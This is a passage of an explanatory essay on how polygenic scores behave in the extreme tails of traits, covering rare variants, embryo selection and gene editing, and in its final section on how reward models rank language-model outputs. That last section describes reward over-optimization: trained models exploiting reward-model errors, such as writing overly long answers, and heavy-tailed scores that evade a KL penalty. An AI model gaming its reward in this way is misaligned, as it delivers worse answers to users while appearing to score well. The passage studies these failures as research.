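To show how this affects prediction, the researchers imagined a disease that occurs in exactly the 1% of people with the highest red cell distribution width. They compared the odds of disease (the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it) between people in the top 5% of scores and people with middling scores. The ratio of the odds would have been 4.1 if the straight line had held, but it was 1.8. If 1% of people with middling scores had the disease, a ratio of 4.1 would mean that about 4% of high scorers had it, and a ratio of 1.8 would mean that about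 1.8% did. For the lowest 1% of haemoglobin values, the expected ratio was 3.7 and the observed ratio was again 1.8. Both scores did well when the disease was defined as the most extreme quarter of the population.

An expected odds ratio of 4.1 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.26 between score and trait. With that correlation, people in the top 1% for red cell distribution width should have an average score of about 0.7. A shortfall of 0.5 leaves only about 0.2, so the common-variant score hardly distinguishes these people from anyone else.

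In the other ten significant tails, people had more extreme scores than the line predicted. With a false discovery rate of 5%, about five of the 108 significant results would be due to chance, so chance probably doesn't explain all ten. Souaiaia and colleagues suggest that some variants may strengthen each other's effects, that two copies of a variant may have more or less than twice the effect of one, or that some variants may matter more in certain environments. They did not test these explanations.

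### Illness and measurement error

Any rare cause of extreme values, such as an undiagnosed illness or a faulty blood test, can produce a shortfall if it is unrelated to the score. Souaiaia and colleagues therefore removed people with cancer, pregnant women, and people taking certain drugs that affect the traits, and adjusted for factors such as age, smoking and alcohol. They also dropped values more than 6 standard deviations from the average.

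They then repeated the analysis in three other groups and compared the sizes of the shortfalls with those in the main sample:

| Group | Traits | Average number of people per trait | Correlation with main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank members measured twice | 50 | 12,007 | 0.69 |
| UK Biobank members of other ancestries | 55 | 17,407 | 0.62 |
| All of Us, an American health database | 27 | 53,196 | 0.61 |

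The first group is the best check on passing illnesses and faulty tests, because the researchers averaged two measurements taken about five years apart. Its correlation of 0.69 is fairly high given how noisy small tails are. Even random subsets of 5,000 people from the main sample correlated with the full results at 0.72 on average. The All of Us figure comes from much larger samples, so noise explains less of the disagreement, and the shortfalls may really differ somewhat between the two databases.

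Repeat measurements do not rule out lasting causes such as chronic disease or diet. Souaiaia and colleagues expect that environment, measurement error and skewed trait distributions all contributed to their results. A press release from Mount Sinai, the New York institution where several of them work, also describes environment and lifestyle as major causes of extreme values.

### What siblings reveal

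Siblings provide a check that needs no genetic data. Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sibling similarity can reveal key insights into genetic architecture*, worked out how similar siblings should be if a trait depends on many small effects. Let $h^2$ be the trait's heritability, the share of its variance that comes from genes. If one sibling is $s$ standard deviations above average, genes account for $h^2s$ of this on average. Another sibling is expected to share half of that, so

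$$E[s_2\mid s_1]=\tfrac12h^2s_1,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[s_2\mid s_1]=1-\tfrac{h^4}{4}.$$

A sibling's expected trait value follows from the regression formula with a correlation of $h^2/2$. For someone at the 99th percentile, 2.33 standard deviations above average, a sibling's expected value is about 1.1 standard deviations above average if heritability is 0.95 and about 0.6 if it is 0.5.

Large-effect variants change this pattern. A new mutation, absent from both parents, affects only one child, so the siblings of an extreme person look like the general population. A rare variant inherited from one parent has an even chance of reaching each child, so about half the siblings are also extreme and the rest are ordinary. New mutations therefore make siblings less like the extreme person than expected, while inherited variants put more sibling pairs in the tail than expected. These effects could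 cancel out in a simple average, so the method tests for each separately and then combines the results.

The *Nature* study applied the combined test to 17,289 pairs of siblings who were not in the main analysis. Across the 74 traits, the test's results correlated at about 0.60 with those from the polygenic scores. Phosphate again showed no departure, and the other three example traits showed departures in the same tails as before. A flaw in the scores is therefore unlikely to explain the shortfalls. But a severe illness in one sibling can produce the same test result as a new mutation, so the test can't establish that the cause is genetic.

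### Adding rare variants to the score

Souaiaia and colleagues used DNA sequencing to look for rare variants directly. Tails with larger shortfalls tended to have more genes in which rare variants push the trait toward that tail, although the correlation was only 0.33. An earlier version of the study, Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues (2024), *Striking Departures from Polygenic Architecture in the Tails of Complex Traits*, reported 28 rare-variant associations with higher red cell distribution width and five with lower, which fits a shortfall in the upper tail.

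The researchers then added rare variants to the scores, some individually and others as a combined count of damaging variants in one gene. Of the 98 tails with a shortfall, 32 belonged to traits for which they found no significant rare variant. The shortfall shrank in 56 of the other 66. The reduction was statistically significant in 11, where it averaged about half. The shortfall disappeared for low cholesterol and fell by 90% for low albumin, a blood protein, but by only 38% for high red cell distribution width.

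Adding rare variants to polygenic scores increased the share of variance explained by an average of 11.6%, and the odds ratios for being in the extreme 1% by 71.7%. These are relative increases, so a score that explained 10% of the variance would explain about 11.2%, and an odds ratio of 3 would rise to about 5.2. Few people carry the added variants, so most people's scores hardly change. But many carriers are in the tail, and the new score identifies some of them.

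This is strong evidence that rare variants cause part of the shortfall in some tails. The evidence is weaker for the 32 tails without a known rare variant, where the cause could be variants too rare to detect or something other than genes. Among the questionnaire and cognitive traits, the 2024 version reports the most significant result for age at menopause, with a shortfall among women who reached menopause early. This is puzzling because sequencing had found no rare variants that lower the age. Souaiaia and colleagues suggest that natural selection is so strong here that only extremely rare variants remain.

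### Why large effects stay rare

For many traits, people near the middle of the distribution have tended to leave more descendants than people at either end, a pattern called stabilizing selection. This selection keeps variants with large effects rare, because they push many of their carriers toward an extreme. Variants with tiny effects hardly change how many children their carriers have, so they can become common by chance. Common variants therefore tend to have small effects, and many carriers of the rare large-effect variants are in the tails.

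Souaiaia and colleagues simulated this process in a population of 10,000. Without selection, about 1% of people in the top and bottom hundredths of the population carried a rare variant that could cause their extreme value on its own. Under strong stabilizing selection, the share was about 28%, and average scores in the tails fell short of the line, as they did in the real data. The simulated trait depended entirely on genes, so 28% is not an estimate for any human trait. The shortfall was also much smaller when the researchers gave the mutations' effects a normal distribution instead of a skewed one with many tiny effects and a few large ones.

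If selection mainly works against one end of a trait, that end should have the larger shortfall. The researchers tested this with the number of children that UK Biobank members had. For traits where people with higher values had more children, the shortfall averaged 0.20 in the lower tail and 0.05 in the upper tail. For traits where people with lower values had more children, it averaged 0.085 in the lower tail and 0.17 in the upper tail. This fits the theory, but family sizes today are a crude guide to past selection, and a disease can cause both an extreme blood value and childlessness.

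Other work suggests the mechanism is general. *Simple scaling laws control the genetic architectures of human complex traits* (2025) fitted a model of mutation, chance and stabilizing selection to 95 UK Biobank traits. The strength of selection on mutations was distributed similarly across all the traits, which differed mainly in how many places in the genome affect them and how much each place contributes.

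### Very short and very tall people

An earlier study of height found that a polygenic score can work in one tail and fail in the other. In *Common Variants Show Predicted Polygenic Effects on Height in the Tails*, Chan, Holmen and colleagues (2011) studied 1,214 people from roughly the tallest and shortest 1.5% of about 78,000 Norwegians and Finns. They calculated scores from 143 common variants and compared the average scores with those from simulations in which height depended only on those variants and normally distributed noise.

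The tall people's scores matched the simulations at every threshold. The short people's scores were slightly closer to average than in the simulations (p = 0.006), but only because of the shortest 0.25%. The discrepancy was very clear in that group alone (p = 0.000001) and disappeared when the group was excluded (p = 0.53).

Chan and colleagues also compared siblings, whose heights had a correlation of 0.466 in the Norwegian data. If heights were exactly normal and the correlation held in the tails, the siblings' average heights would be close to the predictions below, in standard deviations:

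| People with siblings in the data | Predicted average for siblings | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| Tallest 0.25% | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| Rest of the tallest 1.5% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Rest of the shortest 1.5% | −1.11 | −1.05 |
| Shortest 0.25% | −1.45 | −0.97 |

Siblings of the shortest people were taller than predicted, by far more than the margin of error. They were no shorter than siblings of people who were very short but not the shortest. Siblings of the tallest people were less tall than predicted, but that difference is barely within the margin of error.

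Rare variants could explain the scores of the shortest people. In simulations, the data were consistent with either one variant with a frequency of 0.5% that lowers height by 2 standard deviations, or ten variants with that frequency that each lower height by 1 standard deviation. A single variant that lowers height by 4 standard deviations produced too large a shortfall. Malnutrition, severe infection or chronic disease in childhood could also explain the result, since they make people shorter but not taller. Chan and colleagues could not separate these causes from genetic ones.

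The 2011 study found no departure among the tallest 1%, whereas the *Nature* study found one for sitting height at both ends. Sitting height is a different measurement, but the older study was also less likely to detect a small shortfall. It had about half as many people in each tail, and the variants it used explained only about 10% of the variation in height. By 2022, the 12,111 genetic associations in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* could explain up to 40%. The shortfall a given rare variant causes is proportional to the correlation between score and trait, so it would be twice as large with a score that explains 40% as with one that explains 10%. The common-variant model may therefore have seemed to hold in the 1% tails only because the score was too weak to show a small shortfall. Bradley's score, which was somewhat above the straight line, still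 fits the model well.

### Starting from the trait or from the score

Like the sibling tests and the height study, the main test in the *Nature* study starts with people who have extreme traits. It therefore does not show that people with extreme scores have traits closer to average than predicted.

In the example with the 3-unit variant, 1 in 500 people carries it regardless of score, so it raises the average trait value by the same tiny amount at each score. A line that predicts trait from score therefore stays straight, and someone with a score of +3 has an expected trait value of about 0.9, as the line predicts. But the average score of people in the top 0.1% for the trait is 0.59 lower than expected.

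The rare variant does change a high scorer's chance of an extreme trait relative to an average scorer's. If the trait were purely normal, a person with a score of +3 would be about 18 times as likely to be in the top 0.1% as someone with an average score. With the rare variant, the ratio is only about 7, because carriers fill much of the tail and most of them have unremarkable scores. The low odds ratios for red cell distribution width and haemoglobin are a real example. However, they concern the top or bottom 5% of scores, so they don't show whether the average trait stays on the line among the top 0.1% of scores. Testing that would require grouping people by score and measuring their traits.

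Which of these results matters depends on how the score is used. Ranking people, or embryos before implantation, relies mainly on the average trait at each score, which the rare variants in the example do not change. But someone who warns high scorers about a severe disease needs to know their chance of an extreme outcome, and a common-variant score can overstate how much that chance differs between people.

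When a patient has an extreme blood value but an ordinary polygenic score, a rare variant or a non-genetic cause becomes more likely. *Polygenic determinants in extremes of high-density lipoprotein cholesterol* reports a mix of genetic profiles among patients with extreme levels of this cholesterol. Of those with very low levels, 18.7% carried a rare variant of large effect, while 12.8% had an extreme polygenic score. Of those with very high levels, 10.9% carried such a variant and 19.3% had an extreme score.

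Both the 2011 and 2026 studies recommend sequencing people whose extreme traits do not match their polygenic scores. In *Individuals whose phenotype deviates from genetic expectation defined by common variation*, Baya, Lassen and colleagues found that such people more often carry rare damaging variants in genes known to cause rare disease. So a normal polygenic score is a poor reason to stop looking for a genetic cause in someone with an extreme trait.

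## Can a polygenic score be used beyond the people it was trained on?

Most of these tests involved people similar to those whose data produced the scores. Clinics and companies also apply polygenic scores to other populations and to embryos, and some geneticists have used the same estimated effects to predict the result of editing many variants at once.

### Other populations

Most variants in a polygenic score are markers. They don't affect the trait themselves, but people tend to inherit them together with an unknown variant nearby that does. In another population, the two may occur together less often, and either may be rarer. The score then fails like the rule $y=2a$ in the earlier example, which fitted perfectly only while $a$ and $b$ were equal. *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) estimated that these two differences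 explain 70–80% of the accuracy that European-based scores lose in people of African ancestry, for traits such as body mass index.

Polygenic scores lose much of their accuracy in people of other ancestries. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (2025) cites an analysis of 17 traits in which European-based scores were about 37% less accurate in people of South Asian ancestry, 50% less in East Asian and 78% less in African. If a score explains 25% of the variance in the training population, someone who scores 3 standard deviations above average there has an expected trait value 1.5 standard deviations above average. After a 78% loss, the score explains 5.5% of the variance, and someone with an equally extreme score in the new population has an expected trait value only 0.7 standard deviations above average.

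Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, replaced these broad groups with a continuous measure. They trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 white British members of the UK Biobank and applied them to 36,778 people in a Los Angeles database. They measured each person's genetic distance from the centre of the training sample along the 20 main directions of genetic variation. Accuracy fell with distance for every trait, and the correlation between the two averaged −0.95. Even among people of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the nearest tenth. For height, the nearest tenth of Hispanic Latinos had the same estimated accuracy as the most distant tenth of Europeans.

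The correlation of −0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks because Ding and colleagues calculated each person's accuracy from a model. In the simplest version of that model, accuracy depends almost entirely on distance. The model also assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone, so real accuracy may be lower. Their test on measured heights is more convincing. When they grouped people by distance, the score's correlation with actual height also fell steadily as distance increased (r = −0.92).

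Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, built scores for 15 traits from 336,923 people and measured the squared error of the predictions for each of 69,500 others. Genetic distance from the training group explained only 0.51% of the variation in squared error for height. For most traits, an index of social deprivation explained more of the variation than genetic distance did.

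This is consistent with the earlier result, because a score can be much less accurate in one group than another even when group membership explains little of the variation in individual errors. Suppose a score explains 25% of the variance in a nearby group and 5% in a distant group of the same size, a four-fifths drop in accuracy. The average squared errors are 0.75 and 0.95, in units of the trait's variance. But squared errors vary so much from person to person that knowing someone's group would explain only about 0.7% of that variation.

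Differences between traits are a more serious problem for the idea that accuracy declines steadily with distance from the training sample. Accuracy for weight was highest at intermediate distances, while accuracy for white blood cell traits dropped to near zero only a short distance away. When Wang and colleagues re-estimated the effects of the variants in the score for lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, in people fairly close to the training sample, 31.7% of the effects had the opposite sign, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a blood fat. They suspect that genetic effects on immunity change quickly as populations evolve. Scores for white blood cell traits also became more spread out with distance, so extreme scores were more common in the populations where the scores were least accurate.

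Average scores can also differ between populations, sometimes in the opposite direction from the trait. People of African ancestry tend to have fewer neutrophils, another type of white blood cell, partly because of a variant that is rare in white British people. Ding and colleagues' score left that variant out and gave African Americans higher scores than average. For 30 of the 84 traits in the UK Biobank, the score and the trait changed in opposite directions as genetic distance from the training population increased. A false shift matters most in the tail. If a group's scores are half a standard deviation too high, 3.4% of its members pass a cutoff that only 1% should pass.

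### The expected gain from choosing an embryo

Couples who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos, and some companies offer to rank the embryos by polygenic score. They all have the same parents, so the choice stays within the range of children the couple could have had anyway.

A child's score is the average of the parents' scores plus a random part, because each parent passes on a random half of their DNA. The parents' average is the same for every embryo. The random part has half the variance that scores have in the whole population. If the score explains a share $r^2$ of the trait's variance and the trait has standard deviation $\sigma$, the predictions for sibling embryos have a standard deviation of $r\sigma/\sqrt2$. Let $m_n$ be the expected highest of $n$ standard normal draws. The expected gain from taking the top-scoring embryo instead of a random one is then

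$$G = m_n\,\frac{r\,\sigma}{\sqrt2}.$$

With five embryos, $m_n$ is 1.163. A score that explains 10% of the variance gives 1.163 × √0.05, or 0.26 standard deviations, which is about 1.6 centimetres of height or 4 IQ points. Other cases, in standard deviations:

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
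| 100 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.15 |

Selecting on several traits at once reduces the gain in each. With four unrelated traits of equal weight, each gains half as much as it would if it were the only trait selected.

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used scores that explained 24.3% of the variance in height and 4.3% in IQ. The researchers simulated embryos from real genomes and found average gains of about 2.5 centimetres and 2.5 IQ points with five embryos, as the formula predicts. They also wrote that 1,000 embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain of 10, but that figure comes from an approximation, and the exact ratio is 2.1.

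In 28 large families whose children had already grown up, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and in five was shorter than the family's average. But in random subsets of seven children, the top scorer was the tallest 31.5% of the time, compared with 14% for a random pick.

The formula overstates the gain when a score predicts differences between families better than differences within them. Scores partly reflect the home that parents' genes help shape, along with ancestry and social position, and sibling embryos share all three. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* found that about half of the predictive power for cognitive and educational traits came from differences between families. The share was smaller for height and body mass index.

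*Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports a score that explains 16.4% of the variance in a reasoning test. Choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos would add an expected 5 IQ points if the score worked equally well among siblings, and 2.5 points if its slope among siblings were half as steep.

### What advocates and critics disagree about

Advocates and critics of embryo selection disagree less about the expected gain in IQ than their language suggests. Scott Alexander's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025), which makes the advocates' case and declares a conflict of interest, reports that the company Herasight estimates a gain of six IQ points from selecting among five embryos. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, a critic, calculates in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that selecting among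 ten embryos would gain about six points even with the best possible score based on common variants.

Alexander compares six IQ points to a quarter of the gap between an average person and an average Ivy League student. Gusev notes that when someone takes two IQ tests a month apart, the scores differ by eight points on average. Parents therefore could not see the gain in one child, but that doesn't make it worthless, because test noise averages out over many children and the gain does not. For a single couple, the uncertainty is large. In an optimistic example from Karavani and colleagues, which assumes ten embryos and a much better score than theirs, the chosen child of average parents has an expected IQ of 106 but still has about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100.

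The same small shift can look dramatic for diseases. The usual model assumes that liability to a disease follows a normal curve and that people whose liability passes a threshold become ill. Lowering the average liability by 0.26 standard deviations then cuts a 1% risk to about 0.5% and a 10% risk to about 6%. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024) reports published estimates close to a 50% reduction for schizophrenia and Crohn's disease with five embryos. If screening halves a 1% risk, 200 couples must screen their embryos to prevent one case.

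These estimates assume that the normal curve holds out to the threshold. Where rare variants cause many of the most extreme cases, selecting on a common-variant score will prevent fewer of them. Data on real siblings avoid this assumption. In nearly 12,000 sibling pairs from the UK Biobank, choosing the sibling with the better combined health score reduced risk by a median of 20% across 11 diseases. A later analysis of 20 diseases found a median of about 8%. Both studies came from Genomic Prediction, a company that sells such tests.

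Lencz and colleagues, whose work Capalbo and colleagues review, modelled excluding embryos whose polygenic scores put them in the top 2% or 5% of risk and choosing at random among the rest. They found that this would prevent very few cases of disease, because most people who fall ill do not have an extreme score.

Gusev also argues that some of the benefit depends on the cutoff doctors use for a diagnosis. In Gusev's simulation, choosing among ten embryos cuts the share of people with a body mass index above 40 by almost 45%, but many of the "prevented" cases have only moved from 41 to 40 and would have nearly the same health problems. This objection is good for obesity and probably for psychiatric conditions that vary by degree, but it is much weaker for cancer, which a person either develops or does not.

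Another dispute is about side effects. For example, variants that raise IQ also tend to raise the risk of anorexia. Alexander replies that parents are happy to have a clever child by chance, even though that child carries the same extra risk. Alexander also argues that most genetic correlations between diseases are zero or positive, so selecting against one disease often reduces the risk of others. These arguments are reasonable for embryo selection, because the chosen genome is an ordinary one, but they don't apply to genomes far outside the natural range.

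Ancestry affects these gains too. According to Alexander, Herasight estimates that choosing among five embryos cuts the risk of diabetes by 47% in a European family and 29% in an African one. For families of any ancestry, companies train the scores on today's adults to predict heart disease that the children might develop decades from now, and nobody has followed selected embryos into adulthood.

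### How far can a trait move?

If the effects of variants simply add up, a trait could reach values far beyond any yet observed. Suppose 10,000 variants affect a trait equally, and each has two equally common versions, one of which raises it. The average person carries 10,000 of a possible 20,000 raising copies, with a standard deviation of about 71. Someone 5 standard deviations above average has only about 350 extra copies, while someone with all 20,000 would be 141 standard deviations above average. With $L$ such variants, the limit is $\sqrt{2L}$ standard deviations above average, so it is higher for traits affected by more variants.

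No body could follow this sum to the end, but breeding experiments show that it can hold for a surprisingly long way. In 1896, researchers in Illinois began selecting maize from a single population for high and low protein and oil. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after 100 generations:

| Content of the grain | Starting population | Selected for high | Selected for low |
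|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |

The high lines were still responding to selection after 100 generations, according to *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (2010). The low lines stopped responding, one because there was almost no oil left to remove and the other probably because seeds with less protein would not survive. Both still had genetic variation. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* reports that the low lines responded quickly when researchers reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations.

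*Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* (2012) reports that at least 50 places in the genome contributed to the difference in oil content, each accounting for no more than 2% of it. Chickens bred for weight diverged at over 100 places. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* describes an experiment in which flour beetle pupae kept getting heavier through 130 generations of selection. New mutations probably replaced some of the lost variation.

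These results are strong evidence that many small effects can add up far beyond the original range, but much weaker evidence that a fixed score could guide the process. The maize breeders measured the grain in every generation and chose parents by the result, so they never had to rely on old estimates of each variant's effect. A score trained only once would become less accurate, because selection uses up the variation it can detect and the reshuffling of DNA separates markers from the variants that cause the effects. If a marker and its causal variant separate in 1% of transmissions, their association falls to 61% of its original strength after 50 generations and 37% after 100. Ding and colleagues cite simulations based on dairy breeding in which accuracy fell this way over generations, though breeders can retrain the score on new animals.

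Measuring one trait also does not show what happens to others. Karavani and colleagues note that selection for production and growth has caused serious health problems in dairy cattle and broiler chickens.

### Editing many variants at once

Editing would skip the generations in between. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, published in *Nature*, modelled what would happen if someone edited up to ten of the most important known variants for each of several diseases. They expect such editing to become feasible within about 30 years. Their predictions for lifetime risk were these:

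| Disease | Without editing | After ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |

Five genetic edits would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. Ten edits would change most other risk factors in the study, such as blood pressure, by about one standard deviation.

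The predictions are so large because editing can use protective variants that hardly anyone has. Suppose a protective variant has a frequency of 1% and lowers a trait by half a standard deviation per copy. It explains only 0.5% of the trait's variance, so it adds little to a polygenic score's accuracy. But nearly everyone has no copies, and giving them two would lower the trait by one standard deviation.

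The same rarity makes the prediction an extrapolation. Only 1 person in 10,000 has two copies of that variant, so the estimate comes mostly from people with one copy and assumes that a second has the same effect as the first. The chance that someone naturally has two copies of all five such variants is 1 in $10^{20}$, so no data could show their combined effect. Genetic studies and breeding experiments suggest that most variation is additive, but harmful interactions between rare variants could easily have gone undetected.

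Editing also requires more of the score than selection does, because the variants it identifies must be causal. An embryo with a good marker usually has the good causal variant too, because parents pass on DNA in long stretches. Changing only the marker does nothing to the trait and may affect something else. Visscher and colleagues assumed for illustration that all the variants they edited were causal, although geneticists have established this for very few. For a trait like blood pressure, mistakes reduce the benefit in proportion to the effects of the wrong variants. For a disease, the loss can be much larger. If the two most important variants for coronary artery disease were not causal, the predicted risk would fall by a factor of 9.5 instead of 32. Effect estimates inflated by the winner's curse would reduce the benefit further.

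The paper also models natural selection against people far from the average, and a future environment in which the variants matter less. Both reduce the predicted benefit, and selection could make editing harmful. Carmi, Greely and Mitchell (2025) argue in a reply in the same issue, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven*, that the technology carries considerable risk for uncertain benefits. In *Briefly Noted*, the Center for Genetics and Society criticised *Nature* for publishing the analysis at all.

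In September 2026, Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* described attempts to change single letters of DNA in one-cell embryos. Some attempts succeeded completely, but others caused unpredictable changes, and the researchers concluded that the method was not safe for clinical use. Editing dozens of variants would create many more chances for such errors.

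Visscher and colleagues discuss a proposal to allow only combinations of protective variants that already occur in living people, which would reduce the extrapolation. They estimate that one person in two billion carries ten particular variants that protect against Alzheimer's disease, so a few such people may be alive today. Their existence would show that the combination is survivable, but there would be far too few of them to measure its effect on disease. Maize breeders could check their progress every year, but the first people with edited genomes would take decades to reach the age at which most of these diseases appear.

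## Do reward models rank the highest-scoring outputs correctly?

Like a polygenic score, a reward model learns mainly from ordinary cases, and people then use it to find exceptional ones. A reward model's scores are much easier to check than the effect of editing a genome, because researchers can generate thousands of answers to a question and see whether the top-scoring ones are right. In most tests with up to 32 answers per question, the top-scoring answers are better than average. The exceptions are concentrated in certain tasks. Training a language model to produce high-scoring answers can also cause failures that picking the top-scoring answer from a few does not.

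### How developers train and use reward models

A reward model is usually a language model modified to output a number. To train it, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, along with a person's choice of the better one. Training adjusts the scores $r$ to fit these choices, assuming that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

A score difference of 1 point means people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 points means 95%. A typical language model rarely writes excellent answers, so its answers provide few examples of how to rank excellent ones.

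Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the model may write answers that it would almost never have written before. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, equal to a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. If the base model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the trained model gives it with probability $\pi(y)$, this divergence is

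$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero if training changes nothing. If the trained model gives only answers that together made up 1% of the base model's output, in the same proportions as before, it is log 100, or about 4.6.

The best trade-off between score and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$. A 3-point advantage in score multiplies an answer's odds against a competitor by about 20 when $\beta=1$ and by about 400 when $\beta=0.5$.

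Best-of-n also changes the distribution of answers that users see. The KL divergence from the original distribution is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 3.2 for n = 64 and only 10 for n = 60,000.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Over-optimization means optimizing a score so hard that it keeps rising while the true value falls. Measuring it precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold reward.

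The gold reward rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain over the base model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak. For example, if the true reward peaks at n = 32, the gain disappears by about n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

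Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. This is good evidence for the formula, although $d$ increased only from 2.4 to 3.2 over that range.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the true reward fell less. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

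KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning reached a much higher divergence for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the smaller reward model's score instead, the curves looked much more alike. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the training early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the smaller model's score but not the gold reward, though this may depend on the training settings.

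Regression to the mean explains why the true reward rises less than the score. It doesn't explain why the true reward falls, because with independent, normally distributed errors it would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the training distribution. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

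The artificial judge limits what these experiments can establish. It had the same architecture as the reward models it was used to test, so they may share errors that a human would notice. The experiments also don't account for any difference between the judge's preferences and what people want.

### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives such a rule by assuming that the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

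A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different answers. If a share $p$ of them are relevant to a given question, the data cannot identify anything better than the best of about $2pM$ answers. The best of $m$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. Separately, a KL divergence of $K$ limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even if the true rewards are known. The average gain is therefore at most

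$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this limit. Beyond a KL divergence of about $\log(pM)$, further optimization can improve answers only a little and may make them worse. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of about $\log n-1$, so there is little reason to increase n faster than the number of relevant comparisons.

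To test the rule, they used a judge with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest true reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80% for $\sqrt M$ and 57% for $M$. These results are strong evidence that extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns, but only weak evidence for the square root, though it fit significantly better than $\log M$ for the two larger reward models when the labels had no noise.

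If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only about 40%. The rule describes the best attainable gain, so it does not predict how far the true reward falls with further optimization.

### Why a KL penalty can fail completely

Kwa and colleagues proved that if a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed, a language model can reach any average score, however high, with a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. The construction picks a very high score $t$ and raises the total probability of answers scoring above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds about $c$ or more to the average score, at a KL cost of roughly

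$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)}.$$

Suppose the base model's answers score above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, so one in a billion scores above 1,000. Raising the share of those answers to 1% adds at least about 10 points to the average score. The resulting KL divergence from the base model is 0.15, less than the 0.19 from picking the better of two answers. Getting the same gain from answers that score above a million requires a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If scores are normally distributed, the required KL divergence instead grows in proportion to $t$, so a KL penalty discourages the model from targeting extreme scores, as intended.

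In the heavy-tailed case, nearly all the answers are the same as before, so the average true reward hardly changes if true rewards are light-tailed. The theorem shows such a language model exists, but ordinary training might not find it. In the example, training would have to find answers that the base model gives one time in a billion. Kwa and colleagues think reinforcement learning is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence, in which case the true reward could also rise.

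A different penalty can close this loophole. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence, which for orders above 1 charges more for making very rare answers common. At order 2 it is

$$\log\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

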